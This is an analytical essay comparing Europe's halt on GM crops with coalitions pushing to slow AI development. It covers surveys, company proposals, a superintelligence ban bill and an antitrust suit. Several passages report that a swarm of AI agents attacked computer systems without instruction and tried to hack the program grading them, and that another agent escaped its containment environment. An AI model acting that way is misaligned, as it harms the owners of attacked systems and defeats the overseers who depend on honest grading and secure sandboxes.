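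The figure for the public is less reliable. Genetic Literacy Project's *Pew survey* (2016), from a website that favours biotechnology, reports that 57% of the 1,480 adults Pew surveyed in May and June 2016 thought GM food at least as safe as other food. In 2014, less than two years earlier, 57% had called GM food unsafe. Opinion probably didn't reverse that fast. The 2016 question compared GM food with ordinary food, which many Americans also distrust. In the 2014 survey, 69% thought food grown with pesticides was unsafe, though most of them presumably kept eating it.

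### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

Few Europeans paid attention to GM crops before late 1996. *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?* (Bonny, 2003) traces the growth of opposition in France, where even parliamentary debates in 1992 had interested only a small circle. The first American shipments came at a bad time for the industry. In March 1996 the British government had admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably spread to people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. The French had also learned that patients had received blood contaminated with HIV, and that officials had been slow to act on asbestos. Bonny argues that these affairs persuaded people that companies and governments sometimes disregard health risks to protect other interests. That distrust hurt GM crops, although they had caused none of the scandals.

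Campaign groups made good use of the opening. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth led the early opposition in France, joined by a farmers' union, organic growers and anti-globalisation groups. They sent press releases, leaflets and model letters to politicians and food companies, went to court, and were early users of websites and mailing lists. Greenpeace's French branch had been in serious financial trouble, and its opposition to GM crops restored its finances and standing. The public thought much less of industry. In a late 1999 survey, 51% of French people disagreed that the biotechnology industry was doing a good job for society, and 25% agreed.

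Supermarkets acted before governments did. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, describes how a small British chain, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced that its products would contain no GM ingredients. Larger chains followed, more to stay competitive than because they thought the food was dangerous. People took these decisions as confirmation of their fears. Members of focus groups told Gaskell's team that they had been eating unsafe food for years and nobody had told them.

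*GMO lobbyists think EU concerns about GMOs have gone away*, by the campaign group GMWatch, instead attributes the withdrawal to experiments in which the scientist Árpád Pusztai found that GM potatoes harmed rats. But Iceland, the first chain to act, announced its decision in March 1998, five months before Pusztai described his results on television. The experiments therefore can't have started the withdrawal, though they may have sped up the other chains' decisions.

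Competition explains why a few determined shoppers could have such an effect. Suppose that 5% of a supermarket's customers would go elsewhere to avoid GM ingredients, and the other 95% don't mind. The supermarket gains by dropping the ingredients as long as replacing them costs less than losing the 5%. Hardly any shoppers would have changed supermarkets to get GM soya, so supermarkets faced little pressure from customers to keep it.

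Governments had a harder time stopping GM crops, because the European Commission could approve a crop if national ministers failed to agree. It did so in January 1997 for an insect-resistant maize, over the objections of most member states. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The five held 30 of the 87 votes among ministers, and 26 were enough to prevent a decision. The Commission could still have overridden them, but it no longer wanted to. The halt therefore had no legal basis, and applications went unanswered.

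Public opinion was moving in the same direction, though less sharply than the usual figures suggest. Gaskell classed Europeans as supporters or opponents of GM food by whether they found it useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Opponents rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999, but these percentages cover only people whose four answers fitted a common pattern, who were less than half the sample by 1999. Among everyone surveyed, consistent opponents rose from 20% to 24%, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%. Many Europeans had stopped supporting GM food without becoming consistent opponents.

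The countries that blocked approvals had the most hostile publics. In the five countries, an average of 66% of people with consistent views were opponents, compared with 46% in the other ten member states. Gaskell's survey took place a few months after the ministers' declaration, so some of the hostility may have followed the governments' decision, as happened with nuclear power.

### How the United States went ahead

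American regulators had largely decided how to regulate GM food before most people had heard of it. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration decided that food from GM crops needed no special approval or label if it was essentially the same as ordinary food. Farmers began planting GM soybeans widely in 1996, and by 2000 more than half of the American soybean crop was GM. Today more than 90% of American maize, soybeans and cotton is GM.

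Timing explains part of the difference from Europe. Americans were fairly relaxed about GM food while it was spreading. In surveys by the International Food Information Council between 1997 and 2002, far more people were willing to buy GM foods than were reluctant, although Bonny points out that the questions emphasized the advantages. The doubts that Pew recorded in 2014 came about 18 years after farmers had adopted the crops, when a halt would have meant taking away a technology they were already using.

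Most Americans also had little reason to notice GM food. Much of the GM maize and soya went into animal feed, cooking oil and syrup, and packets weren't labelled as GM. Discover's *New Report Highlights Divide between Scientists and Public* (2015) cites research in which more than half of Americans knew almost nothing about GM food and a quarter had never heard of it. In Pew's 2014 survey, 57% of adults thought GM food unsafe, and 35% of those said they always checked for it when they shopped, so only about 20% of all adults did both. Republicans and Democrats had practically the same views on its safety. Neither party was for or against GM food, so voters had no partisan cue to care about it.

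The openness of the American political system had helped opponents delay nuclear reactors, but it was less useful to opponents of GM seeds, because farmers could plant a seed without further permission once regulators had cleared it.

Opponents of genetically modified food instead asked voters to require labelling. California's measure in 2012 began with the support of about six in ten voters. Monsanto, other seed companies and large food manufacturers then helped to raise about $46 million to fight it, while its supporters raised about $9 million. The opposing campaign argued that labels would make groceries more expensive. The measure lost with 48.6% of the vote. Washington State's measure lost with about 49% in 2013. In 2014, Oregon's lost by 837 votes out of some 1.5 million, and Colorado's lost by almost two to one.

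These defeats suggest that the local votes on data centres in 2026, nearly all of which restrictions won, may be a poor guide to a statewide vote on AI models. A statewide vote might attract tens of millions of dollars in campaign spending, which a town's vote on one building seldom does. In the labelling campaigns, leads of as much as 30 points disappeared once voters heard about costs.

Vermont's legislature passed a labelling law in 2014, to take effect in July 2016, after voters in large states had rejected labelling. Food companies that sold nationally had to choose between making special packaging for a state of about 620,000 people and labelling their products everywhere, and other states were likely to write different rules. The industry asked Congress to step in, and in July 2016 President Obama signed a law that required disclosure nationwide and cancelled the states' own rules.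 Companies could comply with words, a symbol or a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone. Disclosure became compulsory in 2022. Campaigners got a national rule, but the industry had done much to shape it, and it came much too late to affect whether farmers adopted the crops.

### Who opposed GM food

More educated people usually feared GM food slightly less. Bonny reports that in a 2001 survey of about 16,000 people in the EU, 56% called GM food dangerous, compared with less than 54% of those who had studied beyond the age of 20. Differences between countries were far larger. More than two-thirds of people in France, Greece and Luxembourg thought it dangerous, compared with less than 47% in the Netherlands, Britain, Finland and Sweden.

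The most detailed analysis is Rousselière and Rousselière (2017), *Is biotechnology (more) acceptable when it enables a reduction in phytosanitary treatments?*, which uses 15,650 answers from the 2010 Eurobarometer. The questions were about apples genetically modified to resist disease and so need less pesticide. When the added gene came from another species, 27.5% thought the apples should be encouraged, compared with 44% when it came from wild apples.

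With other traits held constant, people who had stayed in education longest were five points more likely than those who left earliest to call the gene from another species a promising idea. They were also nine points less likely to call the wild apple gene risky. But they were no more likely to want either technique encouraged, and were six points more likely to want a label on apples with the foreign gene. So the claim that the better educated approved more is only partly right. They saw more promise in the idea, but that didn't turn into support for promoting it. (The analysis also held interest in science constant, so it leaves out any effect that education has by making people more interested in science.)

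Later European surveys seem to show the reverse. The European Food Safety Authority commissioned one in April 2019 with 27,655 interviews, according to its *2019 Eurobarometer on Food Safety in the EU* (2019). Respondents chose their concerns about food from a list of topics. GMWatch reports that 30% of people who had studied until age 20 or later chose GM ingredients, compared with 19% of those who had left school by age 15. Eurobarometer's *Food safety* (2025) found a smaller gap in the same direction when people named their worries unprompted.

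| Survey | Answer | Longest educated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2001 | GM food is dangerous | under 54% | 56% of all adults |
| US, 2014 | GM food is unsafe to eat | 38% of postgraduates | 57% of all adults |
| EU, 2019 | Chose GM ingredients from a list of concerns | 30% | 19% of those who left school by 15 |
| EU, 2025 | Named GM organisms unprompted as a concern | 7% | 4% of those who left school by 15 |

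The top two rows show how people judge GM food when asked about it, while the bottom two show whether it comes to mind as a problem. People have to know about GM food before they can name it as a concern. If fewer early school-leavers than graduates have heard of GM ingredients, early school-leavers can look less worried overall even if those who have heard of them are more worried than graduates who have. Similarly, "don't know" answers can reverse the education gap in polls on AI.

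The surveys support this explanation but don't prove it. In 2019, people with more education were more likely to be concerned about most of the food topics listed, not just GM food. In 2025, 9% of people who had heard of nearly all the food topics named GM organisms, compared with 4% of those who had heard of two or fewer. The same confusion could easily arise with AI. Graduates may name its risks more often when a poll asks what worries them, even if they are calmer than other people when asked directly whether AI will do harm.

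### Precaution or a campaign against the science?

Defenders of the European halt see it as a precaution that an informed minority won for everyone. Officials had been wrong about BSE, and the dissenting governments asked for labels and traceability, which the EU then adopted. Most of the public wanted at least that much. In the 2001 survey, 95% of Europeans wanted the right to choose whether to eat GM food, and 71% said they didn't want it at all. Gaskell also found strong support for using GM bacteria to make medicines, so Europeans weren't simply hostile to new technology. People accepted risks when they could see a benefit, and the first GM foods offered shoppers almost none.

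Supporters of GM crops tend to think an activist elite frightened the public and overrode the science, and there is evidence for this too. Debate stayed within small circles until campaigners widened it, and Bonny notes that some of the claims they circulated were partial or biased but gained credibility through repetition. Only about a quarter of Europeans were consistent opponents in 1999, after three years of campaigning. Later scientific reviews didn't find the health harms people had feared.

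A 2019 study by the cognitive scientist Philip Fernbach and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* strengthened that view. In a representative sample of Americans, people with more extreme opposition to GM food scored lower on questions about science and genetics but rated their own understanding of GM food higher. Samples from France and Germany gave similar results. The study surveyed people at only one point in time, so it can't show whether ignorance produces opposition. Its finding also concerns extreme opponents, a small part of the public. Even Pew's more knowledgeable Americans were split, with 48% calling GM food safe and 47% unsafe.

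Older European research gives a different answer to the charge that opponents of GM food are ignorant. Claire Marris and colleagues held focus groups in five countries for an EU-funded study published in 2001, and found that people's objections rarely depended on mistakes about genetics. People asked who needed these crops, who would profit, and whether regulators would act if something went wrong. A genetics quiz doesn't cover those questions. Knowing genetics helps people judge whether GM food is poisonous, but it helps much less in deciding whether shoppers should have a label or whether a government should trust a seed company's data.

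Neither account fits the evidence on education well. In the surveys, Europeans with less education were, if anything, slightly more hostile to genetically modified food, so educated people don't appear to have imposed their fears on a contented majority. Campaigners chose the moment and supplied the arguments, but the public already distrusted the people reassuring it. The food was also easy to attack because it was no cheaper or tastier than what people already ate, so someone with only mild doubts lost nothing by telling a pollster they didn't want it.

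### How long the halt lasted

The EU began approving GM products again in May 2004, after its new labelling and tracing rules took effect. The United States, Canada and Argentina had already complained to the World Trade Organization, and in 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the halt had caused undue delay. It didn't rule on whether GM food was safe. The ruling made little practical difference because the EU was already approving GM crops for import, mainly as animal feed, while supermarkets still didn't want GM ingredients and few farmers wanted to grow GM crops.

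In 2015 the EU let each member state ban the growing of GM crops without proving a risk to health or the environment. Seventeen countries and four regions did so. European farmers still grow almost no GM crops, which GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* attributes to opposition from consumers and the market. This commercial halt has lasted more than a quarter of a century, while the official one lasted less than six years.

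Public concern seems to have faded, though the survey figures exaggerate the drop. In 2010, 66% of respondents said they were worried about GM food when asked about each issue in turn. In 2019, 27% picked GM ingredients from a list of concerns, a method that always produces lower numbers. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotechnology, stresses in *2019 Eurobarometer Reveals Most Europeans Hardly Care About GMOs* (2019) that GM ingredients ranked eighth of 15 concerns. GMWatch argues that people stopped worrying because GM food had gone from the shelves. That is plausible, and it would mean that the low figure reflects the campaign's success as much as any change of mind. Concern would then be more likely to return if GM food did.

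On 17 June 2026, after more than eight years of argument, the EU adopted a regulation that divides plants made with new genomic techniques into two categories. These techniques, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, can change a plant's DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from another species. According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional plants. Plants with more complex changes remain under the strict GM rules. The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 and applies from July 2028.

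The new law preserves much of what the campaigners won. Plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticide can't enter the lenient category, which excludes the traits found in most American GM fields. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, report that the EU still has no such route for gene-edited farm animals. But consumers lose the label on most gene-edited products, according to ARGE Gentechnik-frei (2026), which represents Austria's GM-free food sector. Labels were the five governments' main demand in 1999, and almost every European wanted a choice in 2001.

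Low public awareness probably helped the new rules pass. In 2019, only 22% of Europeans had heard of genome editing and 4% were concerned about it. Farming and food businesses were paying much closer attention, and ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) counts 30 of their organisations in the coalition that welcomed the law. This is roughly what Pepper Culpepper's account of quiet politics predicts.

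Opponents have taken the dispute to court. Slovakia's government has asked the EU's highest court to strike down the regulation, and a German association of organic plant breeders has filed a separate case with others (GMWatch, *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*). Austria voted against the law, and BIO AUSTRIA (2026), which represents the country's organic farmers, wants its government to back Slovakia's challenge. No court had ruled by early December 2026.

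### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

European shoppers could refuse GM food without giving anything up, because an identical-looking alternative was on the next shelf. AI already has willing users, and in Gillespie and colleagues' international survey two-thirds of people used it regularly. Refusing AI also gives much less protection. Avoiding GM soya kept it out of a shopper's diet, but a translator who never uses a chatbot can still lose work to one, and nobody can opt out of a loss of control over AI.

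Supermarkets acted as a veto point outside the political system, and AI has no obvious counterpart. The nearest candidates, the large companies that buy AI services and the cloud providers that run them, expect to profit from AI, whereas supermarkets gave up almost nothing by dropping GM ingredients. Business customers might refuse a product after a privacy or safety scandal, but they would most likely switch to a rival's model, which wouldn't slow development much.

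Europe could also halt GM crops without falling behind in anything its governments considered vital. Its farmers kept importing GM feed from the Americas, and refusing to grow the crops had only a modest economic cost. A government that slowed AI on its own would worry about falling behind economically and militarily. It would also face more pressure from abroad than Europe did when the United States took it to the World Trade Organization over maize and soya.

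GM crops caused no disaster like Chernobyl, but anger over BSE and contaminated blood was enough to make Europeans doubt the officials who vouched for GM food. A scandal over another technology, or over AI companies' earlier products, could likewise make voters doubt official assurances about AI. Such a scandal would help slow AI development only if someone were in a position to refuse the technology, as Europe's supermarkets and ministers were in 1998 and 1999.

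## Whether worry among the educated helps or hinders a coalition for slower AI

European supermarkets could keep GM food off the shelves because they decided what to sell. Their closest equivalents in AI are the heads of the companies that build it, four of whom publicly said in September 2026 that they wanted to slow down. Left-wing senators, right-wing broadcasters, unions and people living near data centres were already asking for some kind of brake on AI. Most voters agree with them, but the company heads, who are best placed to slow development, have quite different aims from most voters' concerns.

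### Who is asking, and for what

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, meaning AI that builds AI. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that society might need more time, that any company or country that slows alone would lose ground to competitors, and that nobody has the means to slow everyone at once. The signers included Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

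On 12 September Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, then tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet. A few days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei the same day, within nine hours according to *AI's most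 powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company to check that it keeps its promises. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' help. Those governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. None of these steps amounts to a pause. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

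OpenAI's leaders then proposed a different kind of limit. On 30 November Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies should cap how capable their systems become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the caps would loosen as safety methods improved. A company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not propose where the first cap should sit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

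Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, for OpenAI's models. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of about 2.7), and models began solving open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1).

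Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that each company measures loss on its own private code, so one company's 0.76 can't be compared with another's. Loss also doesn't reflect what happens after a model's first stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Companies under a cap on loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring answers, and Kaplan thinks that could be more dangerous. He seems to be right about the measurement. Two companies can't keep to a shared limit if neither can tell whether the other is within it, and the people most able to design a cap on capability haven't yet agreed on how to measure it.

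Campaign groups and some politicians want a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, the former adviser to President Trump. In September 2026 the institute put Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders on the programme of its "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington (NPR, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*, 2026).

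Eight days later Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before building advanced systems and get approval before releasing them. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

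*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, may reach further than its title suggests. Casar said it would not pause all AI systems, and that is no doubt the intention, but it defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, a much lower bar than surpassing people at everything. It would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people. Amodei describes the models of 2023 as incapable of significant deception and today's as a totally different picture, so an inspector might find the trait in products already on sale.

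Unions mostly want a say in how employers use AI. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI to write scripts. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts won a contract in 2025 that keeps fully automated equipment out of their ports until 2030. Such agreements slow the use of AI or automation in the workplaces they cover but do not restrict the training of new models. Construction unions often support data centres, because their members build them.

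The campaigns against data centres began locally and are now partly national. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted 142 groups in 24 states that were fighting projects between May 2024 and March 2025. It estimated that local opposition had blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed another $46 billion. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres, mainly because of concerns about electricity, water and pollution.

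### The opposition

President Trump argues that slowing down would hand victory to China. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said at the United Nations in September, where he also condemned a "globalist scheme to control" AI. His argument is a serious objection to a slowdown by one country. If American companies were nine months ahead and worked at two-thirds of their normal speed for 18 months, they would lose six months of progress and most of their lead. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. That delay would erase the whole lead unless Chinese companies also slowed or depended on copying American advances. He wants to keep export controls on China partly for this reason.

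Other company heads dislike the idea of a coordinated slowdown. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg pushed back against it in September, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement. Two weeks later Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page voluntary pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year.

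The Accord gives each side some of what it wanted. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility. It commits companies to safety checks but not to a slower pace, and a legislator who feels pressure to act on AI can now cite it as a reason to wait.

Donors fund both sides, though more of the money seems to be against regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opened in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, opposes candidates who favour strict state rules on AI. Its early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who 15 months later co-signed OpenAI's call for limits. The two positions are compatible if Brockman wants national or international limits but no state ones, though campaigners could reasonably be sceptical. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026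 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards and is not connected to the polling firm Public First.

### The case that educated worry helps

Educated people are more likely to take part in politics. In the 2024 presidential election, according to the US Census Bureau, more than three-quarters of citizens with a bachelor's degree voted, compared with just over half of those with only a high school diploma. But higher turnout alone barely raises the share of voters who are concerned about AI. If graduates are 36% of adults and 77% of them vote, while 58% of everyone else does, graduates make up 43% of voters. With the levels of concern in Quinnipiac University's poll, 86% among graduates and 77% among others, the share of concerned people rises from 80.2% of adults to 80.9% of voters, a difference too small to decide most elections.

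Worry among the educated matters more inside government than among voters, because nearly all the officials who draft AI rules are graduates. An official who takes loss of control seriously can add a reporting or testing requirement to a rule that few voters will read. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was largely this kind of work. It required companies to report to the government when they trained models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and few voters would have noticed. Worried officials can produce a rule faster than a campaign can, but they can't protect it from the next president.

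Educated officials don't necessarily want AI slowed. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents with high education, high incomes and professional jobs cared less than others about putting safety before innovation, and graduates also staff the lobbying firms and AI companies. Educated people do have more influence, but they could use it for or against slowing AI.

Experts have a clearer advantage in raising a danger before it has hurt anyone. Ordinary voters would not have noticed the incident with OpenAI's agents, which caused little economic damage and which Amodei admitted was easy to dismiss. People who understood the systems had to explain why the behaviour was alarming and argue that only the agents' limited ability had kept the damage small. By contrast, people living near Three Mile Island fled without needing experts to interpret the accident for them.

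The past three years give less support to the idea that experts can get action on a forecast alone. An open letter in 2023 asked companies to pause the training of powerful systems for at least six months, but the leading companies carried on. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Company heads called for slower development after AI had sped up its own progress and agents had misbehaved in public. Three years of warnings may have prepared people to interpret those events as they did, but there is no way to check.

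A warning should be more believable when giving it hurts the speaker. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal could be highly persuasive when he argued for tougher courts, against his own interest. Company heads who call their own product dangerous also seem to be arguing against their own interest.

Whether an insider's warning is good evidence of danger depends on how often insiders would give it if the danger were small. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger is serious. A company head would warn of it 90% of the time if it were serious and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings make the product sound powerful and the company responsible. Hearing the warning should raise the voter's estimate only to 39%. Now suppose a researcher would resign in protest 10% of the time if the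 danger were serious and 2% of the time if it weren't. A resignation should raise the estimate from 30% to 68%. These percentages are invented, but the example shows why Coxon's departure could be stronger evidence than Amodei's essay.

AI companies and their employees have a mixed record of acting against their own interests. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from the closed environment meant to contain it, and Altman and Brockman wrote that this had "a real competitive cost". Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. That warning is poor evidence of sacrifice, since companies going public have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. The employees who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill are more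 plausibly speaking against their interest, because the bill could close down much of their employers' business. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who backed it.

### The case that it hinders

Many people will suspect a company that asks for limits on its own industry. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which left subscribers paying for less (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Their main evidence is that the four company heads publicly endorsed the same plan on the same day. They also cite the employees'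 statement from July (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

The plaintiffs don't argue that AI is safe, and their lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that it could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies governed its safety. In their complaint, they accept that each company may slow down by itself and that the companies may all ask Congress for regulation, which American courts generally protect as a form of petitioning. They object only to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down. Four plaintiffs and a lawyer don't represent the public, but many people probably share their view, believing the warnings about AI without trusting the people who give them to set the limits.

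The companies face legal risk even if their motives are good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that antitrust law doesn't allow the defence that competition itself is unsafe. A judge might treat AI differently from engineering, or decide that public statements of support don't amount to an agreement. Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman replied that the companies needn't wait for one.

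Amodei's evaluators are the best answer to the charge of self-interest, because they let outsiders check a company they don't trust. OpenAI's proposal is weaker on this point. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's two essays on capability limits provided for outside checks, although the company had agreed to admit evaluators in September. A suspicious subscriber would expect a cartel to propose a limit that each company measures on its own code and reports without outside verification.

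The groups also differ in their aims. The company heads want to slow the development of the most capable models, while the public worries mostly about jobs, and opponents of data centres talk about electricity and water. Even the bill from Sanders and Casar, who talk a great deal about workers, has no main provision that deals directly with jobs, household bills or privacy. Its main provisions are a ban, a pause, a new department, criminal penalties and international agreements.

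| Group | What it asks for | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and other company heads | Slower improvement of the most capable models, with outside checks | Current products, jobs, data centres |
| Signatories of the October 2025 statement | A ban on superintelligence | AI at or below human level |
| Sanders and Casar | A ban, and a pause until a regulator exists | Most ordinary AI products |
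| Unions | A say over AI at work | Training of new models |
| Opponents of data centres | No data centre nearby | The models, and data centres elsewhere |

The danger is that a government can satisfy one group with a small concession and give the others nothing. The Accord may have done some of this. It promised the outside evaluators that Amodei had asked for, and he signed it, but it gave nothing to supporters of a pause or people worried about work. Campaign groups are also divided. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach" than their ban.

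Slower development would still help several of these groups at once, including workers who need time to retrain. Groups with different motives can form a coalition if the same law gives each of them something it would fight for, but at the moment the benefit to workers is a side effect.

The remaining worry is backlash. People may reject a cause because of who supports it, and AI safety is already associated with Amodei, whom Basu calls a "MAGA bogeyman". Trump has blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers. An experiment by Floyd Zhang, published in 2023, suggests how such backlash can damage experts. Zhang told some Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal less, and were over a third less likely to ask for its articles on vaccines when offered them. The endorsement hardly changed anyone's view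 of the candidates.

An endorsement of a presidential candidate is a much stronger partisan signal than a warning about AI, and Bannon's presence beside Sanders makes it harder to describe the cause as liberal. In AP-NORC's September interviews, conducted after Trump had attacked the calls for a slowdown, a narrow majority of Republicans still said AI was moving too quickly. His attacks may have lowered that share, but there is no comparable figure from August.

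### Two kinds of coalition

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people with different motives. Baptists in the American South supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported the same laws because they got the Sunday trade. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, which pleased both groups.

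The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI in 2023. He cast sincere people who fear AI as the Baptists, and company heads who would like regulation to keep out competitors as the bootleggers. Andreessen has a stake too, since his firm funds companies that such rules might burden. Zuckerberg's opposition to a slowdown fits this account, because an agreement that locked in companies' current positions would hurt those behind the most. But greater optimism about AI would explain his opposition equally well.

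Almost anyone can be called a bootlegger. Companies that already own data centres would profit if towns blocked new ones, because computing power would become scarcer and more expensive. A company that is especially good at reinforcement learning would gain from a cap on perplexity. Finding a bootlegger is therefore a weak argument against a rule but a good reason to check its details, because the interested party tends to change the form of the rule. In 1977 environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal both supported an American law that in practice made new coal power plants install equipment to remove sulphur, even if they burned clean coal. Letting plants choose cleaner coal instead would have cleaned the air for less money, but eastern miners would have lost their customers.

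A narrow coalition of experts, officials and willing companies can win technical rules with little public attention. The best example is California's frontier AI law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill the year before and asked a group of academics for advice. Anthropic supported the new law. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

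Laws like this can also go out of date without anyone noticing. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In his December post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than that. Those models seem to fall below the legal threshold, though a company with even one model above it still has duties under the law. Voters are unlikely to protest over a technical threshold, but experts can correct it if a legislature listens to them.

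A broad coalition wins visible results. It has stopped or delayed billions of dollars' worth of data centres without its members having to agree about extinction, or even have an opinion on it. It also crosses party lines more easily than most causes. Among the elected officials whom Data Center Watch found opposing projects, 55% were Republicans and 45% Democrats.

Such refusals may not do much to slow the most capable models. Suppose a company planned to have 100 units of computing power, with 30 for research and training and 70 for serving customers, and local opposition blocks ten of them. It can keep all 30 for research and serve customers with 60, or build the missing ten in another state. Kaplan also wrote that recent gains in capability have come more from better methods than from more computing power, though he still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.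 A national moratorium would constrain AI companies more than scattered refusals do, since they could not build elsewhere in the country. It would also restrict hospitals and banks that need data centres for other reasons.

Neither coalition has yet produced a binding limit on the most capable models, but they might strengthen each other through what sociologists call the radical flank effect. Herbert Haines found that moderate American civil rights groups raised more money in the 1960s as more radical ones became prominent, apparently because donors preferred to deal with the moderates. Companies that fear a ban may likewise find evaluators and audits more attractive. The White House signed its Accord six days after Sanders and Casar published their bill, which is consistent with this effect. But Basu attributes the Accord to a run of alarming safety failures, and the bill had little chance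 of passing, so it probably didn't frighten the participants.

The effect can also be negative. Modest proposals will suffer if politicians come to see any AI rule as the first step towards prison sentences for programmers, and opponents of regulation in the industry have a strong incentive to present them that way.

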